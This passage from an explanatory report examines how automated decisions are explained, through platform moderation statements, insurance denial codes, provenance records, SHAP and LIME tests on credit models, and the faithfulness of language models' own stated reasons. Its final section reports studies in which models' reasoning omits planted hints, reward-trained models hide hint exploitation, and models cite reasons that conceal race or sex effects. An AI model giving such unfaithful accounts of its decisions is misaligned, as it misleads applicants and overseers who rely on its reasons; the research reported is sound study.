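| YouTube, without adverts | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

Some of the gaps may have arisen because separate teams counted differently. Checking individual statements could not have revealed the gaps, because a missing statement has no fields to inspect.

The free text rarely makes up for vague categories. In *Big data, small answers*, Groesch, Birrer and colleagues (2025) judged the database against its three aims: transparency, scrutiny of moderation decisions and monitoring of illegal content. According to a summary by Ranucci and colleagues, nearly half of the platforms in the study gave no meaningful information beyond the compulsory category.

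Brandes used a language model to grade 25 statements from 25 platforms, then checked the grades. Eighteen had no free-text explanation of why the item broke the rule, and on a stricter reading 24 had none. The one statement that had an explanation on both readings concerned a browser extension, which the platform removed for requesting two named permissions that it did not use. Its developer could check that claim in minutes. Another statement had only "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. In a third, the platform acknowledged that its moderators did not know the date of the content and had entered the date of the decision so that the upload would go through.

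A sample of 25 is too small to show how common such entries are among billions, but it does show what happens when a form requires a value that the person or program filling it in doesn't have. The lender in the invented case would have the same problem if the payroll file had no start date. If its software entered 0 instead, the missing information would become a reason for refusal, and the record would still look complete.

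### Denial codes in American health insurance

American health insurers have used standard codes for much longer. When an insurer pays less than a doctor or hospital billed, it sends an electronic notice with a *claim adjustment reason code* from a national list. Code 50 means the insurer does not consider the service medically necessary. Code 16 means the claim lacks information or contains a billing error, and the insurer must add a second code that gives more detail. Separate letters show who bears the unpaid amount, for example CO for the provider and PR for the patient.

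These codes work well for sorting. A hospital's software can send every claim with code 16 to the billing office and every claim with code 50 to someone who can argue the medical case. But code 50 does not identify which medical criterion the patient failed to meet or which fact the insurer relied on. "Income too low (C12)" in the loan letter has a similar limitation.

Insurers also refuse treatment before it happens, when a doctor asks for *prior authorisation*. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that runs the main public programmes, issued a rule on this, CMS-0057-F, in January 2024. The rule covers private Medicare plans, Medicaid, the children's health insurance programme and plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace, but does not apply to requests for drugs.

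Since 1 January 2026, these insurers have had to give the provider a specific reason for each refusal, however they send it. They have until 1 January 2027 to offer a data interface that will let a doctor's software check whether a treatment needs authorisation and which documents the insurer requires, submit the request and receive the decision. Patients should be able to see the decision and the reason for a refusal through an app.

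The interface will deliver reasons faster but won't make them any better, because the rule does not prescribe their wording. Suppose an insurer refuses a scan because its policy requires six weeks of physiotherapy and it has a record of only two. If the reason field contains both numbers, a patient who completed eight weeks can see the mistake on a phone. If the field contains only "not medically necessary", the patient learns almost nothing.

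### Records of where each fact came from

The *provenance* of a piece of data is where it came from and what people or software did to it on the way. Researchers at King's College London and the University of Southampton worked with the ICO on a loan demonstrator that uses provenance to answer questions. King's College London's *cracking the black box* describes how the demonstrator's fictional lender records every step in PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard.

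PROV represents a process as things, activities and the people or organisations responsible for them, with links between them. In version A of the invented case, the chain behind one fact would run like this:

```
payroll file -> employer_start_date -> months_in_job = 7 -> score 60 -> refused
```

To answer a question, the software follows the links back from the decision and puts what it finds into a prepared sentence. *A Typology of Explanations for Explainability-by-Design* (Tsakalakis, Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team sets this up. A "legal engineer" works out which explanations the law or company policy requires, and data engineers then write the queries and sentence plans. The team avoids generative AI because it considers the output imprecise. It also treats the finished sentences as an aid to the responsible organisation, which may have to add to them for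 a particular person.

The loan demonstrator, which Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues, in *Addressing Regulatory Requirements on Explanations for Automated Decisions with Provenance*, present as a case study, is one of three on the website Open Provenance's *Provenance-based Explanations for Automated Decisions*. An applicant can click on seven questions:

- whether the decision was fully automated
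- which types of data the lender considered
- which data it excluded
- where the data came from
- how recent they are
- whether they are correct
- whether home ownership biased the result

In one refused case, Open Provenance reports that a credit officer, staff member 112, reviewed the automated recommendation. It also gives the date and time of each credit record. In an approved case, the answer about correctness lists the figures from outside sources, such as four open credit lines, a balance of 4,327 and card use of 19.4 per cent.

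None of the seven questions is about why the lender refused, so the demonstrator does almost the opposite of the ranked letter in version A. With the payroll file connected, the answer about correctness could show "months in current job: 7" beside its source, whether or not job length affected the decision. The applicant would find the mistake but would not learn that correcting it would add 10 points and secure the loan.

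The prepared answers can also confuse. In the refused case, the applicant's job title, address and home ownership appear in both the list of data that the lender "considered" and the list that it "excluded". Both lists may be accurate if the lender collected these items and later dropped them, but a reader can't tell that from the answers. The demonstrator also offers to rerun the application with a different home ownership status, which is unlikely to reveal much in a case that excluded it. It offers no such test for job length.

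A provenance record usually covers only the steps taken within the organisation that keeps it. The lender's record would lead the applicant back to the payroll file, but it would not contain the step in which the payroll company mistook a new name for a new employer, unless that company kept a compatible record and shared it.

### Explanation files for other software

Developers who add explanations to a learned model often use a ready-made library. Calibrated Explanations is one that attaches an uncertainty range to each prediction and to each feature's contribution. It can export the result as a JSON file, a common text format for passing data between programs. If the lender used a learned model, part of the file might contain this:

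```
explanation_type: factual
prediction:       predict 0.30, low 0.24, high 0.37
rule:             months_in_job < 12        feature_value: 7
rule_weight:      predict 0.06, low 0.02, high 0.09
```

The model estimates a 30 per cent risk of default, with a range from 24 to 37 per cent, and the applicant's short time in the job adds about 6 points to the estimate. None of the other formats in this section has a field for that kind of uncertainty. A caseworker might review a refusal more closely if the range included the lender's threshold. The library can also export an "alternative" explanation, which gives a rule such as "months_in_job >= 12" and the resulting prediction. This is close to a counterfactual statement, although the new predicted risk may not be low enough for approval.

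Calibrated Explanations' *Explanation Schema v1* makes a feature's value optional. It identifies each feature by its position in the model's inputs, so readers need the list of inputs to tell which feature is meant. An optional "provenance" field describes the origin of the explanation, and its recommended contents are the library version, the time and the program that created the file. These don't show where the applicant's data came from. The schema has no specific field for a policy clause, a human reviewer or an appeal.

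These choices are reasonable for a format that moves explanations between programs. A lender could use such a file to fill the attributions field of a larger record, but the file is not the whole record, even if it passes validation.

### What a format check can catch

A *schema* specifies which fields a record must have and what kind of value each may hold. Suppose the lender's schema requires `months_in_job` to be a whole number from 0 to 720. A program checking records against the schema can reject a blank, "seven" or -7. It will accept 7, 19 and 200, because all three have the right form.

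Some mistakes can be found only by comparing fields. For example, the Calibrated Explanations schema does not check that a prediction lies between its lower and upper limits. The library checks this separately when it writes the file, so a file from another program could be valid under the schema and still contain a prediction outside its limits.

Brandes explored these limits with three invented records and Brandes's own earlier schema for decision records. Brandes introduced one fault at a time, producing 164 faulty versions. The schema check caught all 51 that lacked a required section and none of the other 113, which had an empty field, a missing specialist field or two fields that disagreed. The proportions mean little, because Brandes chose the faults and the schema was permissive. A stricter schema would have caught the empty fields, and additional checks did catch everything else.

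Two other records passed every check. In one, Brandes rewrote a split vote as a unanimous one. Only someone with another source, such as the voting software's log, could discover this. The other record was truthful, but the system had applied a rule for changes made after a medical study began to a change made before it began. A careful reader could find this mistake by checking the stated rule against the listed dates.

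The wrong job length belongs to neither type. The loan record accurately shows that the lender used 7, and the scorecard correctly gives 15 points for it. A format check could help only if the record held a second figure for comparison. If the application form also asked for a start date, the software could flag any case where the form and the payroll file differed by more than three months. It could not determine which was right, since applicants make mistakes too, but it could send the case to a person before the lender sent the refusal.

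Structured records also let an auditor look for the same mistake across many applicants. If the name change affected a whole company, dozens of records might contain the same start date, 1 October 2025, from the same payroll file, and the auditor could find them with one search. The lender could then correct the dates and rerun each case with scorecard version 7. An auditor could not find the pattern from ranked letters, because the affected applicants might have received different top three reasons.

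A lender can use the same record to generate a letter in ordinary language. A template such as "Our records show {value} months in your current job, according to {source}" needs only the value and source fields. If the lender's template prints only the reason codes, the letter omits the 7 months.

The more fields a reason object has, the more an organisation can get wrong or disguise. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners about record-keeping for accountability. Most of those who saw it change their organisation thought the change was positive, but some described colleagues who adjusted or falsified records. In one account, records were changed in bulk before an audit and changed back afterwards.

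### Privacy and secrecy

A full loan record contains someone's income, debts and employment history, so the lender can't publish it the way platforms publish statements of reasons. The DSA database avoids this problem by leaving out personal data and the moderated content, so an outsider can count how many posts a platform removed for fraud but can't see whether any were fraudulent.

Removing the same kinds of information from the loan record would leave an auditor with only the result, the rule and the codes. The auditor could still compare refusal rates but could not find the cluster of identical start dates. A lender could instead replace names with random identifiers and let a regulator or approved researcher see the rest under supervision.

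Lenders also have reasons to keep some fields from applicants. With enough records that show points, a competitor could reconstruct the scorecard, and a dishonest applicant could learn which claims to invent. These risks come from disclosing the attributions and the list of changes, so they give a lender little reason to withhold the recorded job length and its source, which don't show how the scorecard weighs them.

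## Whether ranked factors match what the model computed

A format check can confirm that the attributions in a loan record are numbers, but not that they are right. In version A of the invented case, anyone with the scorecard can check them by subtraction. A learned model has no table of points to compare the attributions with, so researchers use indirect tests. Some attribution tools pass these tests, and others do little better than picking features at random.

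### What it would mean for an attribution to be right

Suppose the lender replaces its scorecard with a learned model, which refuses the same application. Compared with a typical approved borrower, the applicant's card use adds 12 percentage points to the predicted risk of default, missed payments add 8, and the short time in the job adds 5. An old, well-kept bank account subtracts 3.

Software could misreport this in four ways. It could name a feature the model ignores, such as the applicant's postcode. It could get the order wrong and list job length first. It could get the direction wrong and give the old bank account as a reason for the refusal. Or it could get the size wrong and attribute 20 points to credit card use. A letter that lists only ranked factors hides errors of size unless they change the ranking.

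Whether a figure is correct depends on the question being asked. In the earlier example with two interacting problems, 20 was correct for each problem's share of the gap, and 30 for the effect of fixing one. Much of the dispute about SHAP comes from this difference between a factor's share of the gap and the effect of changing it.

Researchers can test an attribution by changing the named features, running the model again and checking whether its output moves more than when other features change. They can also generate data from a formula, so that they know which features matter, and check whether an attribution tool finds them. Comparing tools with each other is a weaker test, because tools can share a mistake and good tools can name different features when several features record the same late payment.

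### Explanation tools tested on credit models

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) reports a comparison by FinRegLab and Stanford researchers. They trained four models on American credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017. A logistic regression and a small neural network used few features, while a gradient-boosted tree model and a large neural network used hundreds. The team then selected 3,000 credit card applicants whose predicted chance of default under the tree model was above 10 per cent, and treated them as refused. Five technology companies and four open-source tools each identified four features behind every refusal.

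Nobody knew the right answers, so the researchers used two indirect tests. In the *nearest neighbour test*, they looked for another applicant with almost the same values on the four named features and checked whether the model would approve that person. If the four features really accounted for the refusal, it rarely should. In the *perturbation test*, they moved the four features in a favourable direction where possible, staying within the range found in the data, and measured how far the predicted risk fell. They repeated both tests with four features picked at random. The averages for the two complex models were:

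| How the tool chose four features | Neighbours the model would approve | Change in predicted risk | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest positive values | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 0 | 2% |

The four successful SHAP entries ranked features by how much they raised the applicant's risk. Two other SHAP entries ranked them by absolute value and did worse, with the model approving 15 to 24 per cent of the neighbours. This is probably because a large negative value belongs to a feature that helped the applicant. If the old bank account had the largest absolute value, the letter would list it first among the reasons for refusal, even though many people with similar accounts are good borrowers whom the model approves. Ranking by absolute value can therefore make the letter wrong even when the attributions are accurate.

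LIME probably did poorly on the complex models because it approximates them with a straight line. On the logistic regression, which is much closer to a straight line, changing the features LIME named reversed 16 per cent of refusals, compared with 9 per cent for the SHAP entries that used positive values. But two of the three LIME entries also ignored the sign, so the study cannot show how much of the failure was due to LIME itself. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) adds that differences in how tools implement SHAP and draw their samples may also affect the results.

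A tool could pass the nearest neighbour test without finding the features the model used. If people with high card balances also tend to miss payments, matching applicants on balances will find many who miss payments. The perturbation test is harder to pass this way because it changes only the named features and keeps the others fixed. Blattner and colleagues also changed the features most closely correlated with the named ones. Changing the features from the successful SHAP entries always moved the predictions more than changing their correlates did, while for LIME this was true in only 56 per cent of comparisons. This is good evidence that SHAP, used with the right sorting rule, can identify features the model actually uses.

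The evidence on order is weaker. The researchers tested whether a tool's first two features moved the prediction more than its third and fourth. On the two complex models, this held for every SHAP entry. On models the companies had built themselves, it held only 50 to 78 per cent of the time, depending on the company.

Even the successful tools often named different features. For the same applicant and the same complex model, two of them shared an average of 1.8 of their four features. When the researchers sorted the features into 14 types, such as loan balances and severe late payments, the overlap rose to about 2.3. This is somewhat reassuring, because lenders do similar sorting when they assign reason codes. But the overlap between LIME entries rose from 0.3 to 1.5 under the same sorting, which suggests some of the improvement comes from having fewer categories.

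The data provider hid the features' exact names, so the researchers could not trace the results to reason codes and letters. Their tests compare tools with each other and with random choice, and cannot establish that any tool found the most important features. FinRegLab's 2026 framework still treats the choice, set-up and validation of these tools as important risk questions for lenders.

### Data with a known answer

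Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, generated data from formulas so that the truly important features were known. Each record had 20 features, but only the first five or six affected which of three classes it belonged to. The class depended on weighted sums of these features in one task, on a mixture of curves and products in another, and mostly on products of pairs in the third. A neural network learned each task, and five methods explained its correct predictions. For four of the methods, the table shows the share of the truly most important features that each ranked at the top.

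| Method | Weighted sums | Curves and products | Mostly products |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 91.5% | 42.3% | 36.7% |
| AGOP-IxG | 89.5% | 51.4% | 52.1% |
| SHAP | 80.1% | 51.5% | 47.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.5% | 44.1% | 46.3% |

No method did best throughout. LIME did best on the weighted sums, but on the last task it barely beat random choice, which would find 30 per cent. AGOP-IxG, Katakam's own method, measures how fast the output changes with each feature, then filters out kinds of change that are weak across the training data. It did best on most measures, including how little weight it gave to features that the formulas did not use. On the last task, SHAP gave those features half of its total attribution.

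These results may understate how faithful SHAP is. Katakam took the correct answers from the formulas, but a faithful attribution should describe the network. The network fitted its training data perfectly, including random errors that Katakam had added, so it had probably learned some accidental patterns in the irrelevant features. A method that correctly reported those patterns would have scored lower. For the two harder tasks, Katakam also defined a feature's true importance as its local rate of change times its distance from the average, which is closer to what AGOP-IxG computes than to a Shapley value. The scoring also ignored signs, so it could not detect when a method got the direction of a feature's effect wrong.

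Katakam then tried the methods on two real datasets, on incomes and credit card defaults, which have no correct attributions to compare against. The test replaced each method's top-ranked features with their averages, retrained the network and measured how far its accuracy fell. The five methods scored nearly the same, and AGOP-IxG came last on the income data. This test measures how well a ranking works for the whole population, so a method could do well on it and still explain one applicant's refusal badly.

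### The same decision with different reasons

Two lenders using different models might refuse the same person and give different reasons, even if both use the same attribution method. To measure how often this happens, Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four types of tree-based model and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets. The study compared the models' SHAP rankings in pairs for the cases where all five gave the same yes-or-no answer, about 68 per cent on average.

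In 35.4 per cent of the 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5, on a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. In 76.8 per cent, the two models differed on at least one of the top three features. On census data about incomes, one tree model relied mainly on marital status, family relationship and occupation, while the regression relied on education, sex and age.

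Tree models agreed more with each other (average correlation 0.68) than with the regression (0.42). In a tree model, the effect of one feature can depend on another, which an ordinary regression can't capture unless someone adds a term for it. Thackshanaramana argues that more data will not close this gap unless the true effects are additive or both kinds of model can represent the same functions.

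In a further experiment, copies of one tree model trained with different random seeds agreed perfectly. This may show very little, because the software uses almost no randomness at its default settings, so the copies could have been identical. Neural networks of the same type had correlations below 0.5 in 34.4 per cent of comparisons.

"The same answer" here means only that the models' predictions fall on the same side of a threshold. If one lender's model predicts a 12 per cent risk of default and another's predicts 60 per cent, both lenders may refuse the loan, but we shouldn't expect their reasons to match. The study also used different SHAP software for the trees and the regression, which may account for some of the difference.

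Disagreement of this kind does not make either attribution unfaithful. Blattner and colleagues found that the successful SHAP entries named only 30 per cent of the same features when they explained the tree model and the large neural network, and treated this as natural if the models had learned different patterns. An applicant with two refusal letters should read each one as a description of that lender's model. Neither letter is a general verdict on the applicant's finances. (Whether a person can use the existence of another good model to challenge a decision is a separate question.)

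Thackshanaramana suggests a reliability score for lenders that have trained several models. The score is the average correlation between the models' factor rankings for one applicant. In tests, a further model agreed with the rankings 89.2 per cent of the time when the score was above 0.7, and 34.1 per cent of the time when it was below 0.5. A lender could send cases with low scores to a person. But a high score wouldn't show that the reasons in the letter are faithful, since Regulation B concerns the model that made the decision, and the attributions for several models could all be misleading in the same way.

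### A small model with misleading SHAP scores

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, make a stronger criticism. They argue that SHAP scores can mislead even when the software computes them exactly. One of their examples has only two yes-or-no features. In loan terms, it could look like this:

| Short time in job | High card use | Risk score |
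|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Yes | No | 1 |
| No | Yes | 1.5 |
| No | No | −0.5 |

An applicant with both problems scores 1, because everyone with a short time in the job does, whatever their card use. Létoffé and colleagues call a feature *relevant* if it belongs to some minimal set of facts that guarantees the output. Here a short time in the job is enough by itself to guarantee the score, so job length is relevant and card use is irrelevant.

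To compute the SHAP scores, we start with the average score of all four rows, 0.75. If we know only that the applicant's time in the job is short, the expected score rises to 1. If we know only that card use is high, it is 1.25, the average of 1 and 1.5. If we know both facts, it is 1.

- Job length adds 0.25 if it comes first and takes off 0.25 if it comes second, so its average is **0**.
- Card use adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its average is **0.25**.

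A letter based on these scores would name card use and leave out job length. Létoffé and colleagues give similar examples for models with smooth outputs, so the problem isn't limited to yes-or-no features. They blame the quantity that SHAP averages, the expected output when only some features are known, rather than Shapley's formula itself. They would replace that quantity with 1 if the known features guarantee the output and 0 if they don't. In the example, this gives job length a score of 1 and card use a score of 0.

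They also compared rankings from the two approaches on 11 datasets, using an overlap measure on which 1 is a perfect match. They concluded that the rankings were essentially uncorrelated. That seems too strong, because the average overlap ranged from 0 on images of handwritten digits to 0.84 on a small flower dataset. For complex models, the software for their replacement checks its guarantee only against a sample of cases, so a case outside the sample could break it.

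The example depends on the model's odd behavior for people with high card use, whose risk rises from 1 to 1.5 if they stay longer in the job. A one-way constraint on job length, of the kind described earlier, would forbid this, so the effects of job length could not have opposite signs and cancel out to 0. An irrelevant feature could still receive a small share, so the constraint wouldn't fully answer Létoffé and colleagues' objection, but it would prevent the worst result.

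The factor scores also depend on the benchmark. If we compare the applicant with someone who has neither problem and scores −0.5, instead of with the average of all four rows, job length gets 0.5 and card use gets 1, so the letter would at least name both. But the applicant couldn't work out what to change from either set of factor scores. Fixing card use alone leaves the model's score at 1, fixing job length alone raises it to 1.5, and only fixing both lowers it.

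### Why attributions may not predict the effect of a change

This last problem is very general. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a result about methods with two properties, both of which SHAP and integrated gradients have. A method is *complete* if the attributions φⱼ add up to the gap between the output for this person, *f(x)*, and the average output for the benchmark group:

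> Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

It is *linear* if, whenever a model just adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would get alone.

Under completeness, two models can give a feature the same attribution but respond differently when it changes. Suppose two models predict risk from card use alone. Both predict a 40 per cent risk for someone using 90 per cent of their credit limit, and both average 25 per cent over the benchmark group, so completeness requires the attribution for card use to be 15 points in each. In the first model the risk is still rising at 90 per cent use, but in the second it peaked at 80 per cent and is falling. A small cut in card use would lower the risk under the first model and raise it under the second, and the applicant cannot tell from the attribution which model the lender has.

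Bilodeau and colleagues show that this ambiguity arises for every complete and linear method if the possible models are flexible enough. Someone who sees only the attributions cannot be sure of predicting better than chance whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the output. Increasing a feature with a positive attribution can lower the output, and the output may still depend on a feature whose attribution is zero.

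The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The feature can take a continuous range of values. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof would also work for features with more than a few distinct values.
- The benchmark group includes values outside the neighbourhood of the person's own value.
- The set of possible models includes ones that can bend freely, as neural networks of reasonable size can.
- The reader must reach the right conclusion for every model in the set, using nothing but the attributions.

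The result does not apply to linear models, and knowing more about a model can also rule out the cases where these methods fail. If the lender has constrained the model so that more card use never lowers the risk, the second model above is impossible. The worst-case standard is also demanding, since a method could fail on strange models but work on the ones lenders build. However, Bilodeau and colleagues found that these methods could also fail on average, both for simple polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets. They say that complete and linear methods are often less reliable for this purpose than measuring the output's rate of change.

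They advise deciding what question needs an answer and then running the model on changed inputs. In the invented case, the question is whether the wrong job length caused the refusal. The lender can answer it by changing the job length from 7 to 19 and running the model once.

### When an attribution does describe the prediction

None of these criticisms shows that an exact Shapley value fails at its purpose, which is to divide the gap between an applicant and a stated benchmark among the factors. The same inputs always produce the same division. The official commentary on Regulation B also relies on such comparisons, so a lender can reasonably argue that this is what the law requires. That argument works only if the lender has chosen a sensible benchmark, and it doesn't justify a letter that presents the result as advice.

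The different questions have the same answer when a model is *additive*, meaning its output is a sum of separate effects, one for each feature. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) explain in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that in such a model a feature's SHAP value depends on that feature alone. If the feature changes, its SHAP value and the prediction change by the same amount. The scorecard in version A is additive, so correcting the job length would shrink its attribution by 10 points and raise the total by the same amount.

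Complex models are rarely additive overall, but they may be roughly additive for people similar to the applicant. To check this, Günther and colleagues measure the variance that remains in a feature's SHAP value, within a group of similar people, once we know the feature's value. If this variance is at most ε for each of the *d* features, an additive model can match the real one in that group with a mean squared error of at most *d*²ε. The multiplier *d*² is 100 for a model with 10 features but 90,000 for one with 300, so the bound is of little use for the largest credit models unless ε is tiny.

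They propose that whoever supplies an explanation should attach an *explanation card*, which states in plain language what the reader may conclude from it. In their main SHAP example, a doctor uses a model to predict heart disease in a 43-year-old patient. Among similar patients, the SHAP value for age rises with age, so the doctor may think the model would predict a higher risk if this patient were older. But when the researchers increased only the age of one patient in the paper, the predicted risk fell, because the SHAP values of other features also changed.

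To build the card, the software finds the 50 most similar patients and plots their SHAP values for age. It then varies each patient's age, reruns the model and draws lines around the largest and smallest changes in the prediction. If the lines are close together, the doctor can use the plot to judge roughly how age affects the prediction. If they are far apart, the card displays a warning that the plot doesn't show this effect.

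Günther and colleagues also designed a card for loan refusals, to accompany a counterfactual statement instead of SHAP values. The advice is to open a savings account and save 100 German marks, the currency in the old dataset behind the example. It stays valid with higher savings, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account. The card adds that housing and other credits make no difference, but that a change of job or number of dependants might.

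A card could help the applicant in the invented case if it showed how the prediction changed as job length varied from 7 to 24 months. The applicant would see that 12 months made a difference and might wonder what the lender had on file. But the card cannot fix an attribution that has little to do with the prediction. It can only include a warning to disregard the attribution, and the lender must then find another way to give accurate reasons.

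All of these checks assume an honest supplier, and whoever deploys a model can rig its attributions.

### What four exact reasons leave out

Even with perfect attributions and the right benchmark, a short list of factors may explain little of the gap between an applicant's prediction and the benchmark. If a refused applicant's predicted risk is 40 points above the benchmark and the four largest attributions are 3 points each, those four factors account for only 12 of the 40 points. Blattner and colleagues ask how much information lenders lose when they reduce 100, 1,000 or 10,000 features to four codes, and expect the loss to be greater for complex models.

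In their study, changing the four named features reversed only 15 per cent of refusals by the complex models, even with the best tool. In a second task, the companies looked for changes that would get each applicant approved within a year. The researchers asked for about four changes but let the companies suggest more.

| Model | Average changes suggested | Applicants the model would then approve |
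|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 62 | 36% |
| Large neural network | 137 | 27% |

One tool raised the approval rate for the tree model to 98 per cent, but it suggested an average of 235 changes per applicant. Many suggestions were also unrealistic. For the large neural network, 43 per cent of the suggested changes were bigger than any the researchers had seen over a year in their data. The figures would probably be better for applicants who only just missed approval, like the one in version A, because the study drew its 3,000 people from all the refusals, including some far from the threshold.

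The features that counted most in a refusal were often not the ones to change to get approved. For about a third of applicants, the four reasons a company gave for the refusal shared no features with the path to approval it suggested. This is partly because some important features, such as a past default, cannot improve within a year.

Separate attributions also don't show how features change together. Someone who pays off a card lowers their current balance, their average balance and the share of their credit limit in use, which may all be separate features. Blattner and colleagues think this is one reason why changing four features in isolation had so little effect. Correcting an error can also change several features. If the lender's learned model used the number of recent job changes as well as the months in the current job, the wrong start date would have affected both. The attribution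 for months in the job would then reflect only part of the error's effect, and the attribution for job changes might be too small to appear among the four reasons.

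## Whether reasons written by a language model match what it computed

SHAP and similar tools work out reasons from outside a model by running it on many inputs. A language model can write a reason itself, in the same reply as the decision. These reasons read well and usually agree with the file. Experiments show that they carry some information about how the model decides but often leave out facts that changed the decision.

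### How a language model fills in a reason

In version C of the invented case, the lender gives a language model its lending policy and the applicant's file, and the model returns this:

```
verdict: refused
reason:  two missed payments and card balances at 90% of the limit
```

The model generates this text one word fragment, or *token*, at a time, and each token depends on the policy, the file and the text so far. In version C the verdict comes first, so the written reason did not exist when the model produced "refused" and cannot have caused the refusal. The reason may still be accurate, because the network computes it from the same file. But once "refused" is in the text, the model is more likely to write whatever commonly follows a refusal, and missed payments are a very common reason for refusing a loan.

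If the lender asks for the reason first, the reason can influence the verdict, because the network takes it into account when producing "refused". But the network also still has the whole file:

```
verdict first    file -> verdict -> reason     and also   file -> reason
reason first     file -> reason  -> verdict    and also   file -> verdict
```

With either order, the 7 months in the job can make refusal more likely without appearing in the reason. In *reasoning models*, which write a long working text before they answer, the file can also affect the verdict directly.

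*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model's explanation comes from the same process as its prediction, with no access to information about that process. It adds that asking for an explanation may change the decision. A lender that asks for reasons only after a complaint may therefore get reasons for a decision that would have been different if the lender had asked for them when the model made it.

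Lenders can also require the model's output to follow a schema. At each step, the software blocks every token that would break the required format, and the model chooses from the rest. This guarantees that the record has a reason field and that any reason code comes from the lender's list. The schema's field order also determines whether the model writes the reason or the verdict first.

A schema does not make the model's stated reason more likely to be what caused the decision. It can force a false reason, because the model has to pick a code from the list even when none fits. Lenders would gain more by having ordinary software copy the facts into the record, so that "months_in_job = 7" appears whether or not the model's reason mentions it.

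Software can check whether a stated reason agrees with the file, which would catch a letter that cited three missed payments when the file shows two. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of language models that screen résumés, includes a check of this kind but notes that such agreement does not establish whether an explanation represents the model's internal computation.

### Tests with planted hints

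In early experiments, Turpin and colleagues (2023) added cues to questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned them. Models often followed the cue, but their step-by-step reasoning defended the answer on other grounds. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), models could still reach the correct answer, which suggests that the answer did not always depend on the written reasoning. How much it depended on that reasoning varied a lot between tasks.

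In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave reasoning models multiple-choice questions containing six kinds of hint and looked at the cases where a hint changed the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises their results. The reasoning text mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. Texts that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a detailed account is not necessarily faithful. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2 per cent of the time.

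Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions. The share of influential hints that the reasoning mentioned ranged from 39.7 per cent to 89.9 per cent across models. It also varied by type of hint, averaging 53.9 per cent for hints that relied on the user's opinion.

In Young's keyword search, about 87.5 per cent of the working texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. This is Young's most important finding for refusal letters, because a lender would normally base its letter on the final answer. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgment, but a simpler explanation is that a short answer has less room for it. The exact rates are uncertain, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 points apart, but that difference is much smaller than the gap between working texts and final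 answers.

Loan files don't usually contain planted hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, also point out that newer models follow planted hints less often, so tests that rely on them have less to measure. But *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions with no hints added. One sign was that a model gave the same answer to two contradictory questions and argued differently each time. Reasoning models did better than others but were not entirely faithful.

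### Hiring decisions that left out race and sex

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models decide which job applicants to interview, a task much closer to lending. They used real résumés and changed only the signs of race and sex, such as the name. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. In a simple set-up, the models treated the groups almost equally. When the researchers added a real company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent, and the models favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

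The researchers then searched the written reasons for any mention of race or sex, using keywords and a second language model, and found none. They also looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet, a reasoning model, changed its decision when they changed the candidate's race or sex. None of its reasoning texts mentioned either. Some of those decisions might have changed by chance, but chance would not explain why interview rates were 10 to 11 per cent higher for Black and female candidates.

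The study also shows that asking for a reason can change the outcome. When the prompt included Meta's company description and three commercial models answered only yes or no, the racial gap was 6 to 9 per cent. There was no measurable gap when the models had to write their reasoning first, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 per cent.

To find out whether race and sex were at work inside the models, Karvonen and Marks turned to *activations*, the numbers that a network computes at each of its layers. They averaged the activations for texts about one group, did the same for the other group, and took the difference. This gave them a direction *u* that roughly represents race or sex. While a model screened résumés, they replaced each activation *v* with

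> v′ = v − ( ⟨v, u⟩ − b ) u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ is how far the activation lies along the direction, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups. The edit moves every candidate's activation to that midpoint along the direction and leaves the rest unchanged. The gaps fell below 2.5 per cent in every case and usually below 1 per cent. The edit also worked when the only sign of race was membership of an alumni group at a historically Black college.

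This is strong evidence that the models' internal representation of race and sex produced the gaps. But the researchers searched the reasons given by commercial models and edited the activations of four open-weight ones, so they didn't directly compare any model's reasons with its own activations. The method also requires access to the network and a suspected factor to test. In version C, the lender would have to suspect job length before it could look for a matching direction.

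### Comparing the facts that mattered with the facts cited

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, developed a method for checking a model's stated reasons that needs only its inputs and outputs. In their opening example, GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, chose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials it chose the woman 74 per cent of the time, citing age, skills and character. The researchers then swapped the applicants' sexes and changed nothing else. The model now chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time. It did not cite sex as a reason in either version.

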